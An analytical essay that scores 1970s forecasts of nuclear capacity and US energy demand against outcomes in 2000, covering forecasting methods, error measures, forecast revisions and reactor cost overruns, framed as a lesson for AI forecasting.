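# How 1970s Forecasts of Nuclear Power and Energy Demand Turned Out, and What They Imply for AI Forecasts

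## How energy forecasts were made in the 1970s and how they can be scored

In the 1970s governments, international agencies, utilities and academic groups published numerical forecasts of how much energy people would use, and how many nuclear plants they would run, up to the year 2000. Most of the numbers proved far too high, and the nuclear ones missed by the most. The "most likely" figure of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the world's nuclear capacity in 2000, which Goodman and Krymm adopted in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, was 3,600 gigawatts (GW). At the end of 2000 the IAEA counted 438 reactors with a capacity of 351 GW. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about one large reactor, so the difference comes to more than 3,000 large reactors that nobody built. (These are figures for installed capacity, the most that plants can deliver at once, as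 distinct from the electricity they produce over a year.)

People now forecast AI capability and data centers' electricity needs by extending steep growth curves in much the same way. The 1970s energy forecasts can already be checked against what happened because their target year has passed.

### The forecasters and their reasons

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and it forecast the industry's growth until Congress broke up the agency in 1974. Its forecasting passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna, compiled world totals. Electric utilities made load forecasts, which projected the demand for power on their own systems. Academic and foundation studies included the Ford Foundation's *A Time to Choose*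 (1974), which came out of a $4 million project, and a large National Research Council study that began in June 1975 and led to several volumes, including *U.S. Energy Supply Prospects to 2010* (1979).

Utilities had to order plants years before the demand for them appeared. The federal government's *National Energy Outlook* (1976) reports that a project begun in 1967 took about five years and one begun in mid-1974 about nine, and that planning for a large plant had to start ten years ahead. A utility's load forecast for 1984 therefore largely determined what it ordered in 1974.

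### Seven percent a year

For most of the period after the Second World War, US electricity use grew by about 7% a year. A quantity growing at that rate doubles in *n* years, where

$$1.07^n = 2, \quad n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.07} \approx 10.2$$

A utility that expected 7% annual growth and needed ten years to open a plant had to plan for a system twice its current size. Over 25 years, 7% growth multiplies demand by 5.4, while 2% growth multiplies it by only 1.6. An input that changes the forecast this much is a core assumption, because once the forecaster has chosen it, the rest of the model has little effect on the result.

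Planners had decent reasons for choosing 7%. The growth rates below come from *Historical Perspective*, a National Academies chapter on electricity and the US economy, and the doubling times are calculated from those rates.

| Period | US electricity growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 7.9% | 9 years |
| 1950–1960 | 8.1% | 9 years |
| 1960–1973 | 6.7% | 11 years |
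| 1973–1983 | 2.0% | 35 years |

The yearly figures in the *National Energy Outlook* show that electricity consumption grew by at least 5% every year from 1961 to 1973 and almost exactly doubled between 1960 and 1970. Prices fell over the same period because each new plant was larger and more efficient than the last. The *Introduction, Conclusions, and Recommendations* of the same National Academies study puts the fall before 1973 at 3.8% a year after inflation. Investors considered utility shares and bonds among the safest investments.

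Planners also remembered a forecast that had been too low. In 1935 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated the interstate power business, estimated that the country would need a little over 85 billion kilowatt-hours once industry recovered from the Depression. Utilities generated more than 95 billion that same year, according to a paper for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America (ECLA). Planners may well have concluded that underestimating demand was more dangerous than overestimating it.

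But the 7% trend depended partly on falling prices, and the costs behind those prices stopped falling in the late 1960s. The *National Energy Outlook* traced the utilities' troubles to that reversal, which came several years before the oil embargo. Planners who looked at why demand was growing, instead of just extending the trend line, therefore had a warning that growth might slow.

### Four dates

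Four events come up repeatedly in explanations of what went wrong.

- October 1973: Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States. Between December and February the price of crude oil quadrupled. US electricity use dipped slightly in 1974, the first interruption of growth in more than a generation.
- 1979: revolution in Iran disrupted oil supplies and set off a second price shock.
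- March 1979: a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down.
- April 1986: a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe.

US utilities placed their last new nuclear orders of the period in 1978, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. Both accidents came later, so neither can explain why American ordering stopped, though both may help explain why it did not resume. Demand growth had already slowed by then. Load grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982.

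### Five ways of making a forecast

Most utilities in the early 1970s used trend extrapolation, which means they assumed a past growth rate or correlation would continue. Dupree and West of the Interior Department used the same method for the last official US forecast before the oil embargo. They extended growth of 3.6% a year and projected that the US would use 201 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy in 2000, but actual use was 103 EJ, according to *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-range US energy forecasts by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002). Primary energy is the energy in fuels and natural flows before it is converted into electricity or motion.

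The method works well as long as nothing structural changes, which in practice means over short periods. But it gives the forecaster no reason to ask what drives the trend or where it must end. The engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of US primary energy going into power stations had been growing by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. If his trend were extended another 27 years, power stations would consume all the primary energy in the country.

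An econometric model uses regression on past data to estimate how demand responds to income, prices and other variables. The analyst then enters assumed future values of those variables to produce a forecast. Hudson and Jorgenson used such a model in 1979 to forecast US primary energy use of 168 EJ in 2000. In principle, this method improves on extending past trends because it accounts for prices. However, Goodman and Krymm pointed out in 1975 that economists had measured the response to fuel prices only for fairly small changes, which offered little guidance after prices quadrupled.

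End-use models estimate energy demand from who uses how much energy for what. The analyst counts refrigerators, furnaces and motors, estimates how much each consumes, and adds up the results. In California's Sacramento Valley, air conditioning had spread from almost no homes to nearly all of them by the late 1970s. The California Energy Commission reasoned that few homes were left to add it, and correctly expected electricity growth to slow. Extending the past trend would have projected continued growth. End-use models can show when a use of energy is approaching this kind of limit. They are weaker at predicting how people respond to prices and income, and the analysts who use them can be too optimistic about new devices or too focused on small improvements to old ones.

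When data or theory run out, forecasters can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and are shown the group's anonymous answers between rounds. In an early and influential example, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), six panels each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Of the 82 people who took part, half were staff or consultants of the RAND Corporation, the research institute that ran the study. One panel first listed breakthroughs that it thought were both needed and feasible within 50 years. Its members then gave probabilities for when each would arrive, and Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert gave the breakthrough a 50% chance of having happened. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.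 Anyone who disagreed strongly with the consensus had to give a reason.

The purpose is to keep loud or senior people from dominating the group. The rounds may bring the group's answers closer together without making them more accurate. On chemical control of heredity, the middle half of the answers narrowed from a span of 51 years to 26, but the question had also become more precise in the meantime, and Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture how much of the narrowing came from that.

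Finally, scenarios describe what would follow from stated assumptions. The Ford Foundation's staff wrote three for the United States. As the US General Accounting Office (GAO) summarized them, energy use would grow by 3.4% a year under Historical Growth and by 1.8% under Technical Fix, and would level off at about 1.3 times the then-current amount under Zero Energy Growth. The staff argued that the country could choose among these, so it would be odd to treat any one as their prediction.

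### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the ratio of forecast to outcome. For the IAEA's nuclear figure, this ratio is 3,600 divided by 351, or about 10. For Dupree and West's forecast, the ratio is just under 2.

Ratios are easy to understand, but they make long forecasts look worse because a small error in the growth rate compounds. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the number of years gives the approximate error in the annual growth rate. A forecast that is 20% too high after five years has a smaller ratio than one that is 100% too high after 25 years, but its growth rate is off by about 3.7 percentage points a year, compared with about 2.8 for the longer forecast. The growth rate in Dupree and West's 28-year forecast was too high by only about 2.4 points a year.

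The nuclear forecast does badly on either measure. Capacity would have had to grow nearly 16% a year from the 92 GW that Goodman and Krymm expected for 1975 to reach 3,600 GW by 2000. Growth of 5.5% a year from the same start would have been enough to reach the actual 351 GW. The growth error is usually the better measure for comparing forecasters, but the ratio is more useful to the people who have to pay for surplus power stations.

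Many forecasters also gave a range, which can be scored by interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them. The AEC's range for world nuclear capacity in 2000 was 2,450 to 3,950 GW, and even the bottom of that range was seven times the actual capacity. One miss is little evidence about a forecaster's general accuracy. A hundred forecasts of the same quantity in the same year are not a hundred times as much evidence, because a single surprise can make them all wrong. When a range is labelled only "minimum" and "maximum", with no probability attached, readers can't tell how often the forecaster expected to be wrong. A miss by a factor of seven is a serious error whatever probability was intended, but finer judgments about calibration are mostly impossible for this period.

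### Scenarios and warnings

All of these scores require an unconditional forecast. A conditional forecast is a claim about what would follow if some condition were met, so it can be tested against the outcome only when that condition is met.

Goodman and Krymm's article contains both kinds of number. They offered 3,600 GW as a reference case, so the outcome of 351 GW counts against it. They also gave 5,300 GW, which assumed that every constraint peculiar to nuclear power would disappear within ten years and that utilities would choose what to build on cost alone. Those constraints remained, so the ratio of 5,300 to 351 doesn't measure how accurate their forecasting was.

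A scenario can also give the right number for a year but the wrong trend, which limits the credit its author deserves. The physicist Amory Lovins published a "soft path" for the United States in 1976 to show that a low-energy future was feasible. Its figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, as Craig and colleagues note, while nearly every conventional forecast was too high. But Lovins's curve was falling by then, while actual use was rising by 1.7% a year. The match is good evidence for Lovins's argument that the economy could run on that much energy, but weaker evidence that the soft path described how it would get there.

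A conditional forecast can be tested when its condition holds. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their consumption forecast was still more than 60% too high, so the fault was in the model. Sanstad and colleagues later showed that 1980 forecasts of this type give the correct consumption only if energy prices are set several times higher than they actually were. They blamed the models' inability to represent technological change that the economy itself generates.

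This makes it easy to call a failed forecast a scenario afterwards. The best protection is to check what the author wrote at the time and to treat anything described as "most likely" as a prediction.

Warnings are also hard to score because they can prevent what they predict. If a forecaster warns of a shortage and people respond by building plants or saving power, the shortage never comes and the forecast looks wrong. Craig and colleagues count such a forecast as a success, and Gordon and Helmer had already listed self-defeating prophecies among the objections to their own method. The argument is sound, but it is also a convenient excuse unless someone can show that people acted on the warning in time. The EPRI Journal (1978), the magazine of the utilities' research institute, reported that in 1977 the Federal Power Commission had warned of a "distinct possibility" of electricity shortages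 as early as 1979 and thought them almost certain by the mid-1980s. By 1982 utilities had about 33% more capacity than peak demand required, against a normal margin of 20%. Large plants begun in response to the warning could not have opened by then. The surplus came from plants already under way and slower growth in demand, so the warning looks simply wrong.

A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. California's analysis correctly predicted that demand would slow, and it fed into state efficiency standards that lowered demand further.

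### Can anyone validate a long-range energy model?

The Department of Energy's statistical agency sponsored a three-day symposium on this question in May 1980, whose proceedings appeared as the National Bureau of Standards' *Validation and Assessment of Energy Models* (1981). James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND gave a discouraging answer in 1992. By their account, a model can earn high confidence in its predictions only if the situation it describes meets four conditions:

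1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure also stays constant when conditions outside the model vary.
4. People can collect ample and accurate data on it.

Satellite orbits meet these conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Craig and colleagues argue that long-range energy forecasting fails the second and third. Both failures showed after 1973, when the embargo turned attention to efficiency and energy use stopped rising in step with national output, as it had for decades. More data from before 1973 would only have made forecasters more confident that the relationship would hold. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) reach a similar conclusion about models of nature in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, arguing that natural systems are never closed.

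Energy models can be useful even if nobody can validate them. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, defends several legitimate uses for such models, and in energy work they at least force people to check that supply and use add up. Their forecasts can also be compared with outcomes, but a model's past accuracy doesn't show that it will be right again. In 1963 Hans Landsberg and colleagues at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, forecast US energy use to 2000 by assuming steady growth. Their forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled: energy use grew faster than they expected in the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo. Their medium projection for 2000, 141 EJ, was more than a third too high.

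## Nuclear capacity and cost forecasts compared with what was built

In 1974 the AEC and the IAEA each forecast nuclear capacity for 1980, 1985, 1990 and 2000, and Goodman and Krymm printed both sets in 1975. The table compares the forecasts with the capacity that existed at each date, all in GW.

| Year | AEC, world | IAEA, world: most likely (maximum) | World outcome | AEC, US | US outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
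| 1980 | 198–269 | 255 (287) | 120–135 | 85–112 | about 52 |
| 1985 | 521–695 | 663 (850) | 230–250 | 231–275 | about 80 |
| 1990 | 1,050–1,475 | 1,350 (1,850) | 311–340 | 410–575 | about 100 |
| 2000 | 2,450–3,950 | 3,600 (5,300) | 351 | 850–1,400 | 97.5 |

The world total for 2000 is the IAEA's count, and *International Energy Outlook 2003* (2003), from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, gives almost the same number. The US figure for 2000, which covers 104 reactors, is also a count and comes from EIA testimony.

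The outcomes for earlier years are less precise, but the imprecision is small compared with the forecast errors. *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* (Juhn and Kupitz, 1996) gives the world's nuclear output as 692 billion kilowatt-hours in 1980 and 1,402 billion in 1985. The table's capacity ranges are estimated from this output, assuming that reactors ran at 60–65% of capacity in 1980 and 65–70% in 1985. The 1990 outcome must lie between the 311 GW that *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* (Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues) gives for the end of 1988 and the 340 GW that Juhn and Kupitz give for 1994. The US figures before 2000 are the number of working reactors (71, 96 and 112) multiplied by their approximate average size.

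Every outcome was below the AEC's range, even as early as 1980. The IAEA's most likely figure for 1980 was about twice the actual capacity. The forecast annual growth rate was 13 to 15 percentage points too high over the first five years, about 10 points too high over ten years, and just over 9 points too high over 25 years. The error per year was largest over the first five years, which should have been the easiest to forecast. Reactors took so long to build that nearly every one that could open by 1980 was already on order in 1974.

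The AEC also overestimated nuclear capacity outside the United States, where it expected 1,600 to 2,550 GW in 2000, or 6 to 10 times the actual 253 GW. Its forecasts for the United States were 9 to 14 times the actual capacity. American regulators and utilities can explain some of the difference between the US and foreign ratios, but they can't explain most of the world's shortfall.

Goodman and Krymm also collected forecasts, made between 1962 and 1974, of US nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast was 40 GW in 1962, 75 in 1964, 95 in 1966 and 145 in 1967, as utilities placed their first large wave of orders. It peaked at 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 132 in 1972 and 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the forecast made 18 years ahead was closer than the one made six years ahead. The 1962 forecasters were presumably lucky, since they could not have foreseen either the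 boom in orders or the delays that followed. The 1974 forecasters knew what had been ordered, but their figure was still about twice the actual capacity.

Goodman and Krymm wrote that the outlook had come to depend on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast, and they listed financing, licensing and public attitudes among constraints that nobody could quantify. They built their reference case largely from national plans. Groups of national experts supplied the figures for the industrial countries of the OECD, which accounted for 2,600 of the 3,600 GW. For developing countries, the IAEA extended a market survey that had included missions to 11 of them. For the Soviet Union, Goodman and Krymm extrapolated the past relationship between its program and the American one, so any error in the US forecast carried over to the Soviet one.

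They judged that the result would hardly change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third, but they reported no similar check on construction costs or the growth of electricity demand. They were partly trying to estimate how much uranium and enrichment the world would need, and their main worry there was a shortage. In their conclusion, they contrasted the uncertainty about dates with "the certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role".

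### Two figures with doubtful origins

Two larger numbers circulate as 1970s forecasts for 2000, and neither is safe to use as it stands.

One figure, 4,450 GW for the world, is attributed to the IAEA. It is not among the forecasts Goodman and Krymm printed, but it is exactly halfway between the IAEA's most likely figure of 3,600 GW and its maximum of 5,300 GW, so someone probably averaged the two. The average has no clear meaning because the maximum was a hypothetical ceiling, and including it raises the apparent error from a factor of 10 to nearly 13.

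The other is 1,200 GW for the United States. Marvel and May, in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, attribute it to the Department of Energy's Energy Information Administration, without citing a document. This is hard to believe, because the department was created only in 1977, when official forecasts were already far lower. Marvel and May add that the same forecast had capacity growing by almost 700 GW between 1990 and 2000, which implies about 500 GW in 1990. Both numbers fall within the Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 ranges of 410–575 GW for 1990 and 850–1,400 GW for 2000. The most likely source, though this is a guess, is the commission's 1972 edition, *Nuclear power 1973-2000*. If so, 1,200 GW is a real official forecast attributed to the wrong agency. The error matters because a 1972 forecast was made before the oil embargo, with less information than the Department of Energy would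 have had.

The AEC's forecast dates from February 1974, during the oil embargo and before most of that year's bad news for utilities. Goodman and Krymm's table wrongly dates it to December, but their reference list has the correct month.

### How the forecasts came down

Official forecasters began lowering their projections almost immediately. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over from the AEC, issued new US projections in February 1975. According to the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ERDA lowered the bottom of the range from 230 to 160 GW for 1985 and from 850 to 625 GW for 2000.

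ERDA cut its low nuclear figure by a quarter but did not lower its forecast of energy demand. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, a review from the same laboratory, notes that the AEC had used ERDA's three projections of total energy use a year before. The lowest was about 142 EJ in 2000, compared with actual use of 103 EJ.

By early 1979 the government had lowered its expectations for 2000 to about 340 GW. In a study after Three Mile Island, the GAO used that number as its top case alongside two restrictive ones. If the government issued no more construction permits but utilities finished every plant that already had one, capacity would peak at 152 GW. If only plants more than 75% complete received operating licenses, it would peak at 64 GW. The actual 97.5 GW fell between the two restrictive cases. It was about a third less than the GAO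 expected under a ban on new permits, although the government never imposed one.

The shortfall happened because utilities abandoned plants they had permission to build. By 2003, they had ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124 of them. The government had issued 177 construction permits but only 132 full operating licenses. Between 1975 and 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37, bringing total cancellations to 53 by the end of 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident may have contributed to the 71 later cancellations, but the collapse was already well under way.

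Orders fell elsewhere as well. *Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 IAEA article by Krymm and Charpentier, lists worldwide orders for 52 reactors in 1974, 32 in 1975, 20 in 1976, 12 in 1977 and 9 in 1978. The 1974 orders totaled about 53 GW, a record for one year. The IAEA's reference case would have required utilities to open about 225 GW a year through the 1990s, more than four times that record. Anyone could have made this comparison in 1975, and it would have been a reason to doubt the reference case even before orders fell.

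Using results from an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, Krymm and Charpentier lowered the forecast for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, less than half the figure Krymm had published five years before. The bottom of the new range was still nearly three times the actual capacity that year. Their range for 1985, only five years ahead, was 289 to 353 GW, which also proved too high.

Semenov and colleagues found that the IAEA had repeatedly cut its low estimate of nuclear capacity in 2000, by a total of about 300 GW between 1980 and 1987. They acknowledged that actual growth had "consistently been lower than repeated forecasts". In 1996 Juhn and Kupitz forecast 367 to 375 GW for 2000, which was still 5% too high. They reasoned that every reactor that could open by then was already under construction and that the only uncertainty was delay.

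| Forecast for 2000, world | GW | Ratio to outcome | Error in annual growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1975 | 3,600 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| IAEA, 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 2.9–4.7 | 5.4–7.7 |
| IAEA, 1996 | 367–375 | 1.05–1.07 | 0.9–1.3 |

These errors are all in the same direction. If forecasters had used new information efficiently, some of their cuts should have been too large, and later revisions would have had to reverse them. Between 1975 and 1996, the IAEA never revised its figures for 2000 upward. Each time, it adjusted to the bad news so far and expected things to go better from then on.

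Capacity has barely grown since. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* reports 377 GW at the end of 2024. The IAEA's current high case for 2050, 992 GW, is lower than the low estimate for 2000 that it published in 1980.

### How much of the error came from demand?

Forecasters usually estimated future nuclear capacity in two stages. According to Lane, they first forecast electricity use, converted it into the generating capacity needed, and allowed for existing plants and retirements to work out how much new capacity was needed. They then decided how much of that new capacity would be nuclear. A nuclear forecast could therefore fail because people used less electricity than expected or because utilities built other kinds of plant.

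For the IAEA's 3,600 GW it is possible to estimate how much each contributed. Goodman and Krymm wrote that this would be close to 40% of the world's total capacity, which puts the total at about 9,000 GW. (Their maximum case gives nearly the same total, since 5,300 GW was to be 60%.) A good figure for actual world capacity in 2000 is harder to come by. Around 1991 Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta, also of the IAEA, put it at 2,795 GW in 1990 and projected 3,809 GW for 2000 in their low-growth case. Taking that projection as the actual total, nuclear power's share in 2000 was 351/3,809, or 9.2%. Then

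$$\frac{3600}{351} \approx \frac{9000}{3809} \times \frac{0.40}{0.092} \approx 2.4 \times 4.3$$

The IAEA's forecast was 2.4 times too high for total capacity and 4.3 times too high for nuclear's share. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, demand accounts for 37% of the error and share for 63%. The IAEA would have forecast about 1,520 GW of nuclear capacity if it had known the total but still assumed a 40% nuclear share. It would have forecast about 830 GW if it had known the share but kept its total.

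This probably understates the role of demand, for two reasons. First, the 3,809 GW still allowed for steady growth in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, whose economies were about to collapse, so the true total was probably lower. Second, utilities don't rebuild their whole system every few years, so a new technology can gain share only through the plants they add. When demand slows, they add fewer plants, and nuclear's share of the total falls short of the forecast even if they choose nuclear as often as expected.

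The calculation can also be done with capacity additions instead of totals. Krymm and Charpentier put world capacity in 1978 at 1,830 GW, of which 109 GW was nuclear. Reaching the 1975 forecast for 2000 would have meant adding about 7,170 GW, 49% of it nuclear. The actual net increase was about 1,980 GW, of which only about 12% was nuclear. If 49% of that increase had been nuclear, the world would have had roughly 1,070 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. By this calculation, slower demand growth reduces the forecast from 3,600 to 1,070 GW, and utilities' preference for other plants reduces it from 1,070 to 351 GW. Each reduction is by a factor of a little over three, so the two contributed about equally.

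I̶t would be a mistake, then, to treat the nuclear forecasts as simply a by-product of the 7% trend in electricity demand.

 Had demand been the whole problem, the forecasts made after the embargo, which assumed much slower growth, should have been nearly right.

A 1977 US forecast overestimated nuclear power's share of electricity by more than it overestimated total generation. Lane's *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* started from conservation-minded forecasts and projected that the US would generate 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, including 4,160 billion from reactors. The country generated about 3,800 billion that year, including 754 billion from reactors. The projected total was therefore 1.6 times the actual figure, while the projected nuclear share, 67% compared with about 20%, was 3.4 times the actual share.

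Despite his paper's title, Lane found no consensus on nuclear power. The forecasts he collected for 2000 ranged from 3 to 99 EJ of heat from reactors, a spread he judged too wide to average. He instead chose a capacity slightly below the average of ERDA's two lowest cases, a choice that must have looked cautious. By his conversion, reactors actually produced about 8.5 EJ of heat in 2000. The only forecasts anywhere near that were two of the Ford Foundation's scenarios, at about 3 and 12 EJ.

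Forecasts of nuclear power's share of electricity missed by less than forecasts of its share of capacity because reactors run for more hours than most other plants. Goodman and Krymm expected reactors to supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing* gives the share in 1999 as 16%.

### What reactors cost and how long they took

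In 1975 the economic case for reactors looked very strong. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if uranium ore tripled in price, while fuel oil cost 1.6 cents. That would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. They wrote that within three or four years the savings would cover the largest difference in construction cost that anyone expected between a nuclear and an oil-fired station, which implies a difference of up to about $280 per kilowatt.

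Krymm and Charpentier still took this view in their article, published in 1980 shortly after Krymm's death. They wrote that economics could not explain the drop in orders, and they looked for the cause in "human and political factors", including opposition to nuclear power. For the United States, at least, the cost records suggest that economics could explain the drop.

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published in 1986, contains the best of these records. It compares the estimates utilities gave the government at each stage of construction with what happened, for 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. It uses "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built instantly at 1982 prices. These include land, labor, materials and equipment but exclude inflation and interest.

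| Construction began | Reactors | Cost estimated at start, $ per kW | Actual cost, $ per kW | Ratio | Months estimated at start | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 | 68 | 132 |
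| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 | 74 | 112 |

Reactors begun in 1974–75 overran their cost estimates by more than $1,700 per kilowatt. Goodman and Krymm's argument allowed for a cost difference of up to $280 per kilowatt between nuclear and the alternatives, or $560 if doubled to account for inflation up to 1982. The overrun alone was about three times that. Other kinds of power station also became more expensive, so the difference grew by less than the overrun, but still by enough to eliminate the margin they relied on.

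Utilities raised their estimates over time, but never by enough. Those that started building in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly the actual cost of the reactors begun in 1966–67, which were just then coming into service. So the utilities seem to have planned for the previous generation's costs while costs were rising steeply. They were even more optimistic about schedules, expecting to take 68 months when the reactors then opening had taken 91.

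Utilities' estimates remained too low even after construction was under way. When the reactors begun in 1970–71 were half finished, their owners put the final cost at $683 per kilowatt, less than half the actual cost. When the reactors were 90% complete, the estimates were still 21% below the actual cost and put completion 22 months too early. A forecaster who used the utilities' own opening dates to add up capacity for 1980 was therefore bound to overestimate it.

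If anything, the table makes the industry's record look better than it was. The sample leaves out cancelled plants and those due to open after 1986. It also includes eight reactors that were only about 90% complete, for which the analysts had to assume the latest estimate would prove correct.

### Why costs rose when planners expected them to fall

Planners expected costs to fall with experience, as they had in other industries. The usual way to express this is a learning curve,

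$$C(n) = C(1)\,n^{-b}$$

where *C(n)* is the cost of the *n*th unit and *b* measures how quickly builders learn. With *b* at 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%. The number of reactors in operation roughly tripled between 1965 and 1975, and at that rate of learning costs should have fallen by about 30%. In the mid-1950s forecasters had assumed that learning and larger plants together would halve the cost of electricity from reactors.

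The cost forecasts had little evidence behind them. Between late 1962 and mid-1966, manufacturers sold 13 American plants at fixed prices, and later estimates suggest the manufacturers bore about half the real cost. Buyers took the prices as evidence that nuclear power was now cheap. As late as 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five plants larger than 500 megawatts, while utilities were already ordering plants twice that size.

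Analysts at the Energy Information Administration tested whether larger reactors cost less per kilowatt. They found that a reactor 25% larger would cost 12% less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. But reactors that much larger took about 18% longer to build, and the longer construction was associated with a 22% rise in cost. Multiplying the two effects (0.88 × 1.22) gives a cost per kilowatt about 7% higher for the larger reactor.

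Large plants also ran less than their buyers expected. Utilities commonly assumed that a reactor would produce about 80% of what it could at constant full power. By mid-1980, American reactors above 800 megawatts had averaged 54%, and smaller ones 66%. US reactors later improved, reaching 88% in 2000.

Whether experience lowered costs depended on who managed construction. When an outside contractor did, the analysts found no relationship between the contractor's experience and the cost of the plant. Utilities that managed their own projects built for about 35% less, and their costs fell relative to the others' as they gained experience. Utilities may have had more reason than contractors to control costs, because they bore the consequences. But the utilities able to manage such a project may also have been more competent to begin with, which a regression on 75 plants can't rule out.

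Regulation is the usual explanation for the rest, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. With other factors held constant, overnight costs were about 9% higher for each year later that construction began. The analysts attributed this increase to the rules in force when construction began, partly offset by industry learning. They could not separate the two effects, because the number of rules and the industry's experience both grew steadily over time. The 9% would also include the effect of anything else that grew steadily.

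Construction time was the other strong predictor of cost. A 1% longer construction time went with a 1.2% higher cost, even with interest and inflation excluded. The analysts thought the added cost came from problems that accompanied delay, rather than from delay itself. Slow projects kept idle workers on the payroll, or laid people off and had to hire again, and morale suffered. They also gave regulators more time to change the rules, which forced crews to tear out and redo finished work. The analysts could not tell from the data how much each of these problems mattered, or how far managers rather than regulators were responsible.

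Utilities' forecasts at the start of construction did not reflect this relationship, since those that expected a longer project did not expect a more expensive one. The analysts could not use a plant's size, location, start date or management to predict which estimates would be furthest off. The whole industry was too optimistic, so averaging many utilities' estimates would not have removed the bias. Some of the optimism was excusable, because nobody starting a plant in 1970 could have known what regulators would require after Three Mile Island.

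Later research attributes somewhat less of the increase in nuclear construction costs to safety rules. Costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site, accounted for more than half of the rapid rise in US costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explains only part of that increase.

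Researchers also dispute whether the American experience was typical. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents work by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They argue that this wider record differs greatly from the usual account of relentless cost increases. The institute favors nuclear power, but the objection is fair, because an analysis of 75 American plants can't establish that reactors must get more expensive everywhere. France, for example, kept building reactors and got 70% of its electricity from them by 1988. Still, countries outside the United States together built at most a sixth of what the AEC had expected of them, so the forecasts could fail even without costs like the American ones.

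## Energy demand forecasts compared with actual use

Forecasts of total US energy use were much closer than forecasts of nuclear capacity. The worst of the well-known energy forecasts for 2000 was about double the actual figure, while the IAEA's nuclear forecast was ten times too high. But nearly all the energy forecasts were too high. In 1979 the Department of Energy summarized dozens of forecasts for 2000, and Craig and colleagues found that actual use was at the very bottom of their range.

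These studies are easy to confuse because they share people and institutions. Hans Landsberg led the 1963 study at Resources for the Future. In 1979 he chaired another, *Energy: The Next Twenty Years*, for the Ford Foundation, which had also paid for the three scenarios of 1974. Sam Schurr led Resources for the Future's own 1979 study, *Energy in America's Future*. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, by the economist Joskow (2003), compared both 1979 studies with what happened.

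Three other sets of figures date from 1976. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, outlined the "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy. The Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, whose director Alvin Weinberg was a prominent advocate of nuclear power, gave a range and thought the lower end more likely. The third set comes from the demand panel of CONAES, the National Research Council's energy study. According to Lovins, the lowest projections the panel was considering in mid-1976 were about 54 quads of fuels plus 16 quads of solar energy, or 74 EJ in total.

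| Forecast for 2000 | Published | EJ | Ratio to actual (103 EJ) | Error in annual growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future (Landsberg), medium | 1963 | 141 | 1.37 | 0.8 |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 1.95 | 2.4 |
| Ford Foundation, Historical Growth | 1974 | 195 | 1.90 | 2.5 |
| Ford Foundation, Technical Fix | 1974 | 124 | 1.21 | 0.7 |
| Ford Foundation, Zero Energy Growth | 1974 | 106 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
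| Dupree and West, revised | 1975 | 172 | 1.67 | 2.1 |
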